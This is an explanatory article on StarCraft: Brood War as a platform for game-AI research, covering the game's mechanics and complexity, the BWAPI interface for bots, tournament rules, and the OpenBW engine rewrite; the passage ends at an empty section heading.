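# StarCraft: Brood War as an AI research platform: BWAPI, OpenBW and the bots built on them

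## The game and why AI researchers took it up

StarCraft: Brood War is a real-time strategy (RTS) game, a war game without turns in which all players build and command their economies and armies at the same time. Blizzard Entertainment released StarCraft in March 1998 and the expansion Brood War, which gave each side new units, that December. The two had sold about ten million copies by 2007, and in South Korea the game supported professional teams and televised leagues. Researchers and hobbyists have also used it to test AI programs, especially since 2009, when programmers outside Blizzard released BWAPI, an interface that lets a program read the game's state and give orders to units. A program that plays without human help is called a bot. OpenBW, a free rewrite of the game's engine, later let BWAPI programs run without Blizzard's executable.

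### One game, from first worker to last building

In a two-player match, each player starts by choosing one of three races. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* (Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2013) describes the human Terrans as having versatile units, the Protoss as having strong units that take a lot of time and resources to make, and the insect-like Zerg as having weak units that take few resources and come in large numbers. The races share almost no units or buildings, so a player who knows one race well still has to learn the other two.

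Each player begins with a headquarters and four workers. The workers mine minerals, the basic currency, and carry back 8 per trip. Blizzard's guide, *General Strategy*, warns against sending all four to the same mineral patch, because only one worker can mine a patch at a time and the other three would have to wait. It recommends two to two and a half workers per patch; past some point, more workers bring in nothing extra. A new worker costs 50 minerals, which it earns back in seven trips, so most players start by making workers as fast as they can. The other resource, vespene gas, comes only from geysers, and workers can't collect it until the player builds a refinery on one. Basic soldiers need only minerals, while upgrades and advanced units also need gas.

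Supply limits how many units a player can have. Each unit uses some, from 0.5 for a Zergling (the small, fast Zerg fighter) to 6 for a Battlecruiser (a huge Terran warship), according to the *Supply* page on Liquipedia, the players' wiki. Certain buildings or units raise the limit, to a maximum of 200. A player who forgets to raise it in time can't make more units until the next supply building or unit is ready.

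A build order is the sequence in which a player makes workers, buildings and units. Good players memorise several, much as chess players memorise openings. In *Intro to StarCraft*, David Churchill, who teaches a course on game AI at Memorial University of Newfoundland, gives a very simple one for Terran: make workers until there are nine, build a supply depot, continue to twelve workers, build two barracks, then produce marines continuously and attack when there are twelve. More ambitious build orders advance through the technology tree, which shows the buildings a player must own to unlock other buildings and the units they produce.

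Players see only what lies near their own units and buildings, a rule called the fog of war. Early on, a player usually sends one worker to scout, and on maps with more than two starting positions it has to find the enemy's base before it can look inside. What it finds matters because early strategy, as Churchill describes it, is a game of rock-paper-scissors. An early attack beats a player who has spent money on a second base. A second base beats spending on defences, because the extra income soon gives that player an advantage. Defences beat the early attack.

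Most games that continue past the first attacks are decided by expansion and battle. Players normally build their first new base at the "natural", a site with its own minerals just outside the main base, often behind a narrow passage that a few units can hold. When armies meet, the player picks targets, pulls damaged units back and tries to fight from high ground, which units below cannot see. Players call this control of individual units "micro" and call running the economy (workers, bases, production, research) "macro". A person has to do both at once. A player loses when all their buildings have been destroyed.

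After a game, players can save a replay, a small file of each side's commands from which the engine reproduces the whole game. Someone without a human opponent can play against Blizzard's built-in AI, but such opponents are a weak benchmark for research. Buro and Furtak (2005), in *On the Development of a Free RTS Game Engine*, observed that the scripts in many commercial RTS games beat novices because their designers let them see hidden units, act faster or collect extra income. They were writing about the genre, not StarCraft specifically.

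### What makes it hard for a program

Brood War runs in real time, advancing in steps called frames. At the "Fastest" speed setting, the engine waits 42 milliseconds between frames, which gives 23.81 frames a second according to StarCraft AI's *Frame Rate*. A chess program can think for minutes without the position changing, but when a Brood War bot thinks for one second, about 24 frames pass, and its opponent may give orders in every one of them. Chance also determines whether some actions succeed, so even a perfect model of the rules could not predict the game with certainty.

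Players also have incomplete information about their opponents. After a scout's brief look at a base in the third minute, a player has to guess what army will arrive in the sixth, and the opponent may have changed plans since the scout died. The number of units adds to the difficulty, because a program can give separate orders to as many as 200 units in the same frame.

For programs that learn, the most important difficulty is the delay between a decision and its result. In their survey, Ontañón and colleagues put a typical game at 25 minutes, or 36,000 frames. If a player decides in the third minute to build a second base and wins in the twenty-fifth, more than 31,000 frames and thousands of other orders, some of them bad, separate the decision from the result. The win alone does not show which of these choices contributed to it. Players also make decisions on several timescales. By the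 survey's rough estimate, a player's control of single units changes about every second, tactics about every 30 seconds and strategy about every three minutes, and each level restricts the ones below it.

### How large the game is

The survey's best-known figure is an estimate of how many positions the game can reach. Take a map of 128 × 128 tiles, which has 16,384 places to stand, and put 400 units on it. If each unit can be on any tile, the number of arrangements is

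16,384^400 = (2^14)^400 = 2^5600 ≈ 10^1685.

For comparison, the survey gives about 10^50 positions for chess and 10^170 for Go.

The figure undercounts in some ways and overcounts in others. It ignores hit points, energy and what each unit is doing. It also places units by tile, but they move by single pixels and a tile measures 32 × 32 pixels; counting pixels would multiply the total by about 10^1204. On the other hand, it treats every unit as distinct, although swapping two healthy marines changes nothing. If all 400 units were identical, this would inflate the count nearly 10^869 times. It also counts states in which buildings have moved or ground units stand on cliffs. Finally, it uses 400 units, the top of the survey's own range, which starts at 50. With 50 units, the same calculation gives about 10^211, which is still more than Go, so the ranking of the three games holds even if the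 exponent of 1685 is unreliable.

Ontañón and colleagues also estimate the branching factor, the number of moves open to a player at one moment. Assuming that a unit can move in eight directions and has at most 16 enemies within range, they find that a Terran unit has between 1 and 43 possible actions, with 20 to 30 typical. Units often have to wait between actions, so they use an estimate of 10 per unit per frame. A player with 50 to 200 units then has between 10^50 and 10^200 combined moves in every frame, not counting the actions of buildings. Chess has about 35 possible moves per turn and lasts about 80 turns, while Go has 30 to 300 and lasts 150 to 200. Raising the branching factor to the power of the game's length gives about 10^123 possible courses of play for chess, at most about 10^495 for Go, and at least 10^1,800,000 for StarCraft.

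Most of the 10^50 combinations differ in ways that affect nothing, and an order to walk across the map stays in force for hundreds of frames. Professionals play superbly with 300 to 500 actions a minute, according to Churchill, which is five to eight a second for the entire economy and army. The counts are still too large for a program to search Brood War move by move, as chess programs search chess, so somebody has to group units, orders and stretches of time into larger pieces first. The counts do not measure how hard it is to play well, and they leave out the fog of war. In *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions*, Buro and Churchill (2012) conceded that complexity alone was not a convincing reason to study these games. They were drawn to them because people coped with the complexity and, at the time, still beat machines.

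Programmers have supplied the larger pieces in two ways. A hand-written bot decides mainly by rules and search procedures that people wrote, rather than by a trained neural network. Reinforcement learning instead trains a program by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward, such as one for winning. In self-play, the program trains against copies or earlier versions of itself.

### From Buro's call to StarCraft

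Michael Buro, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta whose program Logistello had beaten the human world champion at Othello in 1997, did more than anyone to make RTS games a research subject. His 2004 position paper, *Call for AI Research in RTS Games*, set out an agenda that the 2013 survey summarises as managing resources, deciding under uncertainty, reasoning about space and time, cooperating with allies, modelling the opponent, and planning against an adversary in real time. Most of the work on Brood War still fits this list, although the 2013 survey found that nobody had yet worked on cooperation.

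Commercial games offered no way to connect an AI program, so in 2002 Buro's group began writing its own engine, Open Real-Time Strategy (ORTS). It was free software, and users could define new games in a scripting language. Buro and Furtak explained that commercial RTS games run the complete game on every player's computer and merely hide part of it on the screen, so a player who tampers with the software can see the whole map. ORTS prevented this by keeping the full state on a central server and sending each player only what that player's units could see.

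In *Complex Video Game AI Competitions at AIIDE'06*, Buro, Aha and colleagues (2005) proposed contests as a way to measure progress, complaining that published results were hard to judge because the field had no baselines. Their models were chess, checkers and Othello, where years of tournaments had produced steadily stronger programs. The first contest ran in June 2006 on 31 student lab computers, in connection with the conference on Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Digital Entertainment (AIIDE). It had separate events for gathering resources, for tank combat and for a small but complete RTS game with fog of war.

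The complete game never attracted many entries, with only two in each of 2006, 2008 and 2009. In 2006, Michigan's program took 62 percent of the points against Alberta's. *AI System Designs for the First RTS-Game AI Competition* (Buro, Bergsma and colleagues, 2006) noted that neither program had expanded to new resources or built a tank. The organisers pleaded for more entries on their web page, *2008 ORTS RTS Game AI Competition* (University of Alberta, 2008), and repeated the plea word for word in *2009 ORTS RTS Game AI Competition* (University of Alberta, 2009). In 2009, one program won 51 of the 72 matches and the other lost its connection 19 times.

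ORTS was probably better suited to research, but hardly anyone played it. There were no expert human players to test programs against, as Game Developer's *A Brief History of RTS AI Research* points out, so beating the one other entrant didn't show whether a program was any good. Wargus, a free clone of the older game Warcraft II that other researchers used, also lacked expert players, and it had no replays. Work on it stagnated as each group tested its programs against a handful of fixed scripts.

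StarCraft had what these engines lacked. An October 2009 post on the research blog Grand Text Auto, written soon after its author came across BWAPI, listed the attractions: a robust commercial game with distinct races, deep technology trees, many maps and a huge stock of recorded games. A year earlier, Hsieh and Sun had mined thousands of replays to predict what a player was producing. Human players ranged from professionals to amateurs, whom an independent server, ICCup, sorted into letter grades. Buro and Churchill considered easy access to strong human opponents ideal for measuring progress.

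Balance also mattered, because if one race were clearly stronger, a tournament would partly measure who had picked it. TU Dortmund's *CIG 2010 StarCraft RTS AI Competition* (2010) described the game as "extremely well balanced", a judgement supported by a decade of professional play. That balance applies to human players, though, and a bot may play one race far better than another simply because that race suits fast, exact control.

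Researchers moved to StarCraft quickly. AIIDE held its first StarCraft competition in 2010, and Weber based its rules on those of ORTS 2009 (*AIIDE 2010 StarCraft Competition*, 2010). By Buro and Churchill's count, 17 bots entered the full game. There had been two entrants the year before, and StarCraft's fame must explain some of this large increase. The move left researchers with less control over the engine, because they could not read or change Blizzard's code. According to Game Developer's history, the closed platform made it hard to automate the training of programs.

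The main dates, for orientation:

- **1998:** Blizzard releases StarCraft and Brood War.
- **2009:** BWAPI appears, and Alberta holds the last ORTS contest.
- **2010:** AIIDE hosts the first StarCraft AI competition.
- **2016–2018:** Facebook takes up Brood War, DeepMind takes up StarCraft II, and OpenBW comes into use.
- **2026:** Researchers test language models on Brood War.

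## BWAPI: how a program plays the commercial game

Blizzard never built a way for outside programs to play Brood War, and it kept the source code private. BWAPI's programmers therefore had to work out from the compiled program alone where StarCraft stores its data and how it handles a player's orders. They used what they learned to write a free, open-source C++ library. According to Game Developer's history, Weber, who later ran the first AIIDE StarCraft competition, came across the library on Google Code in 2009.

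Michal Kovarik, a programmer from Prague who goes by Kovarex, started BWAPI. A 2013 thread on the players' forum Team Liquid, *Factorio game from the original creator of BWAPI*, sought money for his next project, Factorio, a factory-building game that later became very popular. Most people then came to associate BWAPI with Adam Heinermann. A beginners' guide, *Intro to SCBW AI Development*, calls him "the guy behind BWAPI". The developer of ZZZKBot, a successful Zerg bot, thanks both men in the bot's *Thanks*.

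### Getting inside a closed program

StarCraft keeps the whole state of a running game in its own part of the computer's memory, which other programs can't normally access. A launcher called Chaoslauncher starts StarCraft and makes it load BWAPI as a DLL, a file of code that a Windows program can load while running. Programmers call this injection, and many game cheats also use it. Once loaded, BWAPI can read and change anything in StarCraft's memory.

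BWAPI's developers found where StarCraft keeps its data in memory by reverse engineering, which means studying a compiled program to work out how it functions. According to their technical overview, StarCraft version 1.16.1 always loads at the same memory address, so each item stays in the same place. The developers wrote these addresses into the library and treat the data there as ordinary C++ variables. One address leads to a master structure with each player's resources, supply and technology, which StarCraft also copies unchanged into saved games. Others lead to lists of units, and each unit's record has dozens of fields, such as its hit points, position, current order and the time until it can fire again.

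Some fields in BWAPI are based on guesswork. For example, StarCraft has no obvious "under attack" field, so BWAPI infers this status from a timer for recent events, a method the overview calls a "poor man's implementation".

BWAPI also runs its own code at the right moments by using hooks, which intercept or replace pieces of StarCraft's code. The most important hook is on the game's check for whether someone has paused it, which gives BWAPI exactly one call per frame. Other hooks save replays automatically or start a game without anyone clicking through the menus. To select a map, for example, BWAPI intercepts StarCraft's search of the maps folder and returns only that map.

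A bot's orders enter the game the same way a person's do. When someone clicks, StarCraft adds a command to a queue, and the developers rewrote the function that does this so that BWAPI could call it too. Because StarCraft's commands apply to whichever units the player has selected, BWAPI saves the current selection, selects the bot's unit, queues the order and restores the old selection. The engine then processes the order like any other command, so a bot that plays through BWAPI can't make a marine run faster or build a barracks it can't afford.

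### One frame, step by step

StarCraft, BWAPI and the bot go through the following cycle in every frame:

1. StarCraft advances the game by one frame. Units move, shots land and workers hand in minerals.
2. The hook on the pause check starts BWAPI, which reads the unit records, removes what the player should not know and converts the rest into its own data types.
3. BWAPI calls the bot's event functions, which are pieces of the bot's code that run when something particular happens.
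4. The bot reads whatever it needs and issues orders, which BWAPI adds to StarCraft's command queue.
5. The bot's code finishes and StarCraft continues. The orders take effect a few frames later.

Every bot is built around event functions, which BWAPI calls during the game. It calls *onStart* once, at the beginning, and *onFrame* in every frame. In their reference pages, BWAPI's developers say they expect most of a bot's code to go into *onFrame*. BWAPI calls *onUnitDiscover* when a unit becomes accessible to the bot, for example when an enemy walks into view, and *onUnitDestroy* when a unit dies or otherwise leaves the game. It calls other functions when a building is finished, a unit changes type, a nuke is launched or the game ends. StarCraft waits while the bot's code runs, so tournaments limit how long a bot may take per frame.

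The delay in step 5 exists because every player's computer runs its own copy of the game, and an order has to reach all of them before any can carry it out. According to a 2017 Team Liquid post about programming bots, StarCraft groups frames into "turns" and executes all orders from the same turn together. With a delay of six frames and turns of two frames, orders given in frame 0 and frame 1 both take effect in frame 6. At the Fastest setting, six frames last about a quarter of a second.

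That delay can kill a marine. If a bot orders a retreat only once an enemy has the marine within range, the order takes six frames to arrive and the marine needs another four or five to turn around, and the enemy can shoot the whole time. The post recommends that the bot instead estimate where the enemy will be in ten frames and where its own marine will be in six, and retreat if the distance between those two positions is within the enemy's range. The marine can then stay just outside that range.

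BWAPI offers a partial remedy called latency compensation, which is on by default. As soon as the bot gives an order, BWAPI reports the unit as if it had already obeyed. This is convenient, but the reported state is sometimes wrong. For example, if a bot tells a worker to stop building, BWAPI immediately reports the worker as idle, although it is still building and may reject the next order. The Team Liquid post advises bot authors to turn compensation off.

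### A minimal bot

The following pseudocode is enough to run the opening minute of a Terran or Protoss economy:

```
on every frame:
    free_supply = supply_total - supply_used

    for each unit in my_units:

        if unit is a headquarters and unit is idle
           and minerals >= 50 and free_supply >= 2:
            unit.train(worker)

        if unit is a worker and unit is idle:
            patch = the mineral patch nearest to unit
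            unit.gather(patch)
```

In the first frame, the headquarters starts a fifth worker and the four existing ones set off to mine. They keep mining until they become idle, and only then does the bot need to give them new orders. A worker uses one supply in the game, but the program checks for two because BWAPI doubles all supply figures to avoid fractions, since a Zergling uses half a supply, according to StarCraft AI's *BWAPI and BWMirror (Java)*.

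Without latency compensation, the delay makes the headquarters look idle for several frames after the bot has ordered a worker, so a bot with enough minerals would order more by accident. Bot authors prevent this by having the bot record what it has already ordered. Churchill warns in his lecture that repeating the same command every frame can cause problems, and his sample scouting code checks a unit's last command before sending another.

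This bot stops producing units when it reaches its supply limit because it never builds a supply depot. To build one, the program has to choose a place for it. StarCraft AI's tutorial uses a simple search, which it describes as inefficient. The search starts within 3 tiles of the base and widens to 40, looking for a spot where the game permits the building and no unit is in the way.

### Inside the game or beside it

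A bot can run as a module or as a client. A module is a DLL that BWAPI loads into StarCraft when the game starts. A client is a separate program that exchanges data with BWAPI through shared memory. Both can use largely the same functions.

Modules are faster and get more support from the developers, and BWAPI's *FAQ* recommends them to beginners. But a module has to be compiled with Microsoft's Visual C++, and if it crashes, StarCraft crashes too. A module also shares the game's memory, so a dishonest author could bypass BWAPI's functions and read the opponent's hidden units directly.

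A client can't access the game's memory directly, because Windows keeps the two programs' memory separate. Its author can use any compiler, and the game keeps running if the bot crashes. However, the developers' overview describes the client interface in BWAPI 4 as poorly maintained, with "major design flaws". For example, the interface stores some data in fixed-size lists, which can overflow in a very long game.

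### What a bot may know

By default, BWAPI applies the fog of war to bots. According to BWAPI's documentation, a unit is accessible only while it is visible, so once an enemy moves back into the fog, the bot can no longer look up its position or hit points. If that enemy dies out of sight, BWAPI does not call *onUnitDestroy*. BWAPI also hides the race of an opponent who chose "random" until the bot discovers it.

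The bot therefore has to keep its own record of what it has seen. StarCraft AI's tutorial shows the simplest kind, a list of places where the bot has seen enemy buildings. The bot adds each new building to the list and removes an entry when the place is visible again and the building is gone. StarCraft does some of this for a human player by continuing to draw an enemy building in the fog as the player last saw it.

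BWAPI also blocks human input by default, so nobody can secretly take over a bot's units during a match. Two settings, called flags, change these defaults. *CompleteMapInformation* reveals every unit on the map, and *UserInput* lets a person give commands alongside the bot. A bot can turn them on only at the start of a game, and BWAPI then announces the change to all players. Both are useful for testing, for example to check whether a bot guessed the enemy's army correctly.

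Tournament organisers can add a tournament module, a separate library that allows or refuses certain actions by a bot. According to BWAPI's developers, these include changing the two flags, pausing or leaving the game, changing the speed or latency compensation, and sending chat messages. The module can also record results, move the camera for spectators and disqualify a bot that exploits a glitch.

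These rules work well against accidents but less well against cheating, because a tournament module doesn't stop a bot module from reading StarCraft's memory. As another safeguard, the organisers of the AIIDE competition have required entrants since 2011 to submit their source code and allow its publication. Čertický, Churchill and colleagues, in *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, give cheating as one of the reasons, since nobody could watch every game once the competition ran to thousands of them, but people could still inspect the code.

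BWAPI itself has also leaked small amounts of information. According to its developers' release notes, version 4.3.0 stopped bots from reading the energy of enemy units, which human players can't see and which determines whether those units can cast their spells. It also stopped bots from targeting invisible units in the first frame of the game. Bots built for older versions can still have these advantages, and some competitions have accepted several versions at once. The effect on results is probably small, but nobody seems to have measured it.

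### Exact numbers instead of a screen

Even with the fog in place, a bot and a person play through very different interfaces. The original game's screen shows a person 640 × 480 pixels at a time, which is less than 2 percent of a map of 128 × 128 tiles, measuring 4,096 pixels on each side. For the rest, the person has only a small overview map. In every frame, a bot can read the data of all its own units and all visible enemies anywhere on the map, including each one's position to the pixel, speed and hit points. An attack that a person would have to notice in the corner of the overview map appears in this data like everything else.

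To give an order, a person has to move the camera, select up to 12 units and click in the right place, while a bot only has to specify the unit and the target. A bot that gives each of 20 marines a new order every second issues 1,200 orders a minute, more than twice the top of the range that Churchill gives for professionals, and it never misclicks. Its orders take the same few frames to take effect as a person's, but it can calculate that delay exactly.

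Human players can see at once where an unfamiliar map has narrow passages and where a base would fit. Most bots get this information from a separate terrain library. One such library, BWTA2, can take up to three minutes to analyse a map the first time, but it stores the result for later games.

These differences from human play affect what a result shows about skill, though least in matches between bots, since both sides have much the same interface. If a bot beat a strong human player, the win alone would not show that it had the better strategy, because perfect control of a few units might have been enough. One would have to look at how it won, or limit its orders and repeat the match. A loss is easier to interpret, because a bot that loses to a person despite exact data and unlimited clicks must be worse at something else, such as planning, scouting or adapting.

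Unlike a robot or a program that plays from the screen, a bot using BWAPI also does not have to recognise objects visually. Research on Brood War bots therefore provides little evidence about machine vision. For most researchers this was an advantage, because they could work on decisions without first building a system to read the screen.

### Speed

Researchers who need thousands of games can't wait 25 minutes for each one, so BWAPI lets a bot or a tournament module change the number of milliseconds that StarCraft spends on each frame. The Student StarCraft AI Tournament (SSCAIT), which streams its games to spectators, uses 20 milliseconds instead of 42, which shortens a 25-minute game to 12 minutes. At a setting of 0, StarCraft runs as fast as the computer allows.

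Drawing the graphics then takes up much of the remaining time. BWAPI gives bots access to StarCraft's frame skip feature, which was originally meant for watching replays at 16 times normal speed. According to StarCraft AI, the game then calculates several frames in a row without drawing anything or checking for input. Another tool, bwheadless, runs StarCraft and BWAPI without graphics on Linux, using Wine, a program that runs Windows software on Linux.

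Faster settings don't speed up the bot's own calculations. A bot that needs 10 milliseconds per frame spends six minutes calculating over a typical game's 36,000 frames. Every game also needs its own running copy of StarCraft.

### Other languages and older versions

BWAPI is a C++ library, but many students and hobbyists prefer other languages and have written bindings that make its functions available in them. Weber wrote JNIBWAPI, an early binding for Java. A group at the University of Strathclyde found that it still required a lot of detailed knowledge of StarCraft and built a simpler layer on top of it, which SAIG's *Primal* describes. BWMirror, also for Java, reproduces the C++ interface almost exactly. It works only with 32-bit Java because StarCraft is a 32-bit program. The newer JBWAPI connects to the game as a client.

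CyBW and Pybrood are BWAPI bindings for Python, and other programmers have written bindings for Rust and Lua. Delft University of Technology connected BWAPI to GOAL, a language for programming AI agents. Čertický and colleagues report that over 200 students took the university's course on StarCraft. TorchCraft, which Facebook's researchers used for machine learning, also relies on BWAPI.

Competitions have come to accept several versions of BWAPI because a compiled bot works only with the version its author built it for. In 2012, TU Dortmund expected every entrant in its competition to use version 3.7.3. By 2019, CILab, the South Korean university laboratory that ran the IEEE Conference on Games competition, accepted versions 3.7.4, 4.1.2, 4.2.0 and 4.4.0. Rewriting an old bot for BWAPI 4 takes work, and many authors no longer work on theirs, but organisers want to keep these bots as opponents.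 In 2017, for example, AIIDE automatically re-entered any bot that had won at least 30 percent of its games the year before, unless its author sent a new one.

Version 4.3.0 is missing from the list because it "crashes a lot", as the developers warn on its release page. They fixed the known crashes in 4.4.0, which they released in March 2019 (BWAPI, 2019). This version also measures how long client bots take, so organisers can hold them to the same time limits as modules.

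The developers have also worked on BWAPI 5, which drops modules. Every bot becomes a separate program that connects to StarCraft and waits for a game to start. This would remove the easiest way to cheat and let authors compile their bots on Windows, Mac or Linux. But the developers' setup guide still lists only StarCraft 1.16.1 as supported, and describes support for OpenBW and for Blizzard's newer edition as "being worked on".

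### Why the field stayed on version 1.16.1

BWAPI began at a lucky time. Blizzard released an official patch on 21 January 2009 and no other for eight years, according to the forum post *StarCraft v1.18a Patch Notes*, so the developers could collect their list of memory addresses without an update making it useless.

That changed in spring 2017, when Blizzard released version 1.18 and made the game free in preparation for StarCraft: Remastered, an edition with sharper graphics that came out later that year. A new version stores the data at different places in memory, so BWAPI's addresses are no longer correct. According to a post in the forum thread *Starcraft via BWAPI*, this is the main obstacle to an interface for Remastered. The developers would have to find the addresses and the places for their hooks again, and might have to repeat the work after each later patch.

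Blizzard also added protection against cheating, which is a problem for BWAPI because it gets into the game the way cheats do. In Team Liquid's *An interview with the Devs of StarCraft* (2017), the company acknowledged that this would disrupt add-ons made by players. It had built replacements for the most popular ones and tried to contact their makers, but "some have moved on or couldn't be found". The replacements included customisable keys and automatic replay saving, but not a way for bots to play.

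Researchers had little reason to move anyway. Blizzard said in the same interview that Remastered used the same gameplay code and could play replays from 1.16. It planned to fix only a couple of bugs that affected units, such as one that made the Protoss walkers called dragoons get stuck. Moving would have improved the graphics but barely changed the game, and it would have broken years of bots, tournament software and results. Organisers instead adapted new material to the old version, as when CILab (2022) updated its maps to work with 1.16.1.

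Staying with the old version also causes problems. Tournaments require entrants to own a legal copy of the game, but the version Blizzard now gives away is not the one they need. The old version also runs badly on some modern computers. In *Any Update on BWAPI Support?*, a thread on Blizzard's forum, one player describes spending hours adjusting display settings and still getting a sluggish game, and another recommends running it inside a simulated Windows XP computer.

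### Blizzard's attitude

BWAPI's project page, *The Brood War API*, calls the library a third-party "hack" that violates StarCraft's licence agreement, and strongly recommends buying a legitimate copy of the game. Blizzard kept bots off its official servers, so researchers who wanted to test bots against people online used the independent server ICCup.

Blizzard has nevertheless tolerated the research. The competitions have run openly since 2010, with public websites and live streams, and universities in several countries have taught courses with BWAPI. Players in the thread on Blizzard's forum mention a promise to support BWAPI in Remastered, but they give no source, and nobody from Blizzard replied to confirm it.

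Blizzard put its official effort into the sequel. In November 2016, DeepMind (2016) announced that it was working with Blizzard on a research environment for StarCraft II, and acknowledged the Brood War community's earlier work. Blizzard's *The StarCraft II API Has Arrived* then presented an official interface with documentation, sample bots, a collection of recorded games and a Linux version designed to run in large numbers on rented servers. Brood War researchers had built these things themselves or done without them. BWAPI's FAQ now begins by directing readers who want to work on StarCraft II to Blizzard's interface.

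### Maintenance in 2026

BWAPI is still usable, but its development has nearly stopped. Version 4.4.0, from March 2019, remains the standard release of BWAPI 4. As of March 2025, the last recorded change to the main code repository was on 13 June 2023. Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry for the project, *Brood War API*, listed 128 open issues in July 2024. BWAPI 5 has no announced completion date.

This matters less for running existing bots than it would for most software, because the game doesn't change either. A bot that worked with StarCraft 1.16.1 and BWAPI 4.4.0 in 2019 should still work with them in 2026. The risks are old compilers, 32-bit Java, new versions of Windows and the shrinking number of people who understand the memory addresses. OpenBW, which has its own version of BWAPI, reduces the dependence on Blizzard's program. BWAPI has also adopted code from OpenBW, using its distance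 calculation to correct one of BWAPI's own in version 4.4.0.

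## OpenBW: the engine rewritten as open source

BWAPI lets a program play StarCraft, but it still needs the game itself, a Windows program whose code only Blizzard can change. This hardly matters for a few test games on a desktop computer, but training a bot on thousands of games usually requires many computers at once. Such computers mostly run Linux, and Blizzard supported the game only on Windows and Mac OS. *Multi-platform Version of StarCraft* (Šustr, Malý and Čertický, 2018) adds that running many copies tends to cause licensing problems because those operating systems are proprietary.

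StarCraft is also a 32-bit program, so it can address at most 4 gigabytes of memory. A bot that runs as a module shares this space with the game, which leaves little room for a large neural network. *Pluto*, a neural-network bot from 2026, avoids the limit by running its network in a separate 64-bit process, which the bot's module starts at the beginning of each game.

### Workarounds that keep the original

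The oldest way to run a Windows game like StarCraft on Linux is Wine, which can take a lot of work to set up. Under the instructions for Facebook's TorchCraft library, the user installs the game, the 1.16.1 patch, Microsoft's 2013 C++ runtime and BWAPI, then checks that Wine loads the right versions of two runtime files. Some users also have to edit the Windows registry or emulate a fixed-size desktop. TorchCraft's developers had tested Chaoslauncher only with Wine 1.6, which users of most Linux distributions other than Ubuntu had to compile themselves.

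The tool bwheadless makes Chaoslauncher unnecessary. It starts StarCraft's executable, loads BWAPI into it and can run the game without graphics, which saves computing time. Turning off the sound engine also saves time. Muting the sound isn't enough, according to *Increasing StarCraft Speed*, because StarCraft still processes every sound. But bwheadless still needs Blizzard's executable and, on Linux, Wine. OpenBW's developers wrote in August 2017 that they had abandoned the tool in favour of their new engine, so anyone who relies on bwheadless has to fix its problems alone.

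Šustr and his co-authors, who belong to the Prague group that runs the SSCAIT tournament, packaged all these parts with Docker. Docker puts a program and everything it needs into an image, from which a computer can start many separate copies, called containers. They built their image in layers: first Wine, then StarCraft and BWAPI, then Java for the bots that need it, and then scripts that start games and download opponents from SSCAIT. The containers share folders on the host computer, so all the bots can use one bot's analysis of a map. A user can also give each bot a fixed share of the processor and memory, which makes results easier to reproduce and lets a bot's author imitate a tournament's hardware.

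Docker spares users the installation, but every container still runs the old game under Wine. An early release, described on the Games and Simulations group's *Multi-platform Version of StarCraft* project page, contained Wine 2.20, bwheadless 0.1, BWAPI 4.1.2 and a 32-bit version of Java 8. To watch a game, the user had to connect to the container with remote-desktop software and, because of a bug, choose the map by hand. These are minor inconveniences for someone who wants to test against many existing bots, and the 2026 page for the bot *Steamhammer* still recommends the package. But it doesn't help researchers who want to inspect or change the engine.

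### Writing the engine again

OpenBW (2016) promised a new engine "fully compatible with Brood War" in its first post on Team Liquid, on 9 December 2016. The engine's developer, tscmoo, also wrote the well-known bot of the same name. In the announcement, tscmoo describes having written a Brood War bot "for a while now" and finding the original game difficult to use for machine learning, and says that existing solutions "scale poorly and are not portable". Tscmoo also wanted to watch replays in a web browser. Another volunteer, imp42, coordinated the project and answered most of the questions in the thread.

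Tscmoo used "engine" to mean everything that determines what happens in a game, including how units move, find their way, fight and die, but not graphics, sound or menus. Chris Coxe, who wrote ZZZKBot, asked how anyone could have reproduced all this so exactly without Blizzard's source code. He assumed there had been an easier way than reading disassembly, the compiled program written out as processor instructions, but imp42 replied that there wasn't. BWAPI's developers had studied the same program, but they mainly had to find where it kept its data and where to attach their hooks, whereas tscmoo had to work out every rule that changes the data.

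The first public product was a replay viewer that ran in a browser. At first it supported only games between two Terran players, and tscmoo added the Zerg later in December and the Protoss in January 2017. On 19 June 2017 the team published the engine's source code, along with a version of BWAPI that works with it.

### What "compatible" has to mean

A game could look and feel exactly like Brood War and still be useless for replaying old games. OpenBW has to meet a much stricter standard: given the same map, the same commands and the same random seed (the number that determines all the game's later "random" numbers), every unit must be in the same state as in the original at every frame. Let *s(t)* be the complete state of the game at frame *t*, including the random number generator, and *c(t)* the commands that take effect in that frame. The engine is then a function *F* that computes the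 next state:

s(t + 1) = F(s(t), c(t))

Two engines that start from the same state and have the same *F* stay in identical states for the whole game. If their functions differ in even one situation, their states can diverge as soon as it comes up.

Old replays test this well because a replay contains commands, not positions. To show a 25-minute game, the engine has to compute all 36,000 frames itself, and nothing in the file corrects it when it goes wrong. A tiny error can therefore ruin the rest of the game. Suppose the original stores positions in 256ths of a pixel and rounds down, while the rewrite rounds up:

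1. A marine is 1/256 of a pixel too far ahead after one frame. If the error repeats in every frame, it grows to a whole pixel in 256 frames, or 11 seconds.
2. The marine gets within range of an enemy one frame early and fires first.
3. The enemy stands on high ground, where shots can miss, so the engine draws a random number. Both engines have the same sequence of numbers, but the rewrite has now used one too early, and later shots get the wrong ones.
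4. A worker dies that survived in the real game. Its owner collects fewer minerals, and when the replay reaches the order to build a barracks, the engine refuses it because the player can't afford one.
5. The replay then orders marines from a barracks that doesn't exist.

Players call this a desync. One early user of the viewer saw a game run correctly for at least ten minutes before it went wrong. Another reported a replay in which the workers kept mining and nobody built anything, although the same file played properly in StarCraft.

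The rewrite also has to reproduce the original's bugs. In Brood War, units sometimes get stuck on ramps. As imp42 explained, if OpenBW let them walk up, they would arrive at a battle they had missed in the real game. Tscmoo traced some of these bugs to "protected" maps, which mapmakers had deliberately corrupted so that the map editor couldn't open them. As imp42 remembered it, one bug affects ramps only in the upper half of such a map, which imp42 thought could give an unfair advantage to a player who starts at the top.

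To test the engine, the team could run any of about 250,000 replays from a public website in both OpenBW and the original game and compare the states. In January 2017, imp42 acknowledged that the team had not yet automated this. A year later, imp42 described the engine as "100% compatible with the original game", bugs included, but the team does not seem to have published how many replays it had compared by then or how many had failed.

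The claim is probably close to the truth for ordinary games, since errors in movement or combat would show up quickly in almost any replay. Rare situations are harder to check, because a replay tests only what happened in it. Nearly all of these replays came from people, and a bot may do things that people seldom do, such as giving 20 units new orders in the same frame. A mismatch is also not always caused by OpenBW, since one player in the thread had a replay that ended with the wrong winner in StarCraft itself.

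### Moving a bot to the new engine

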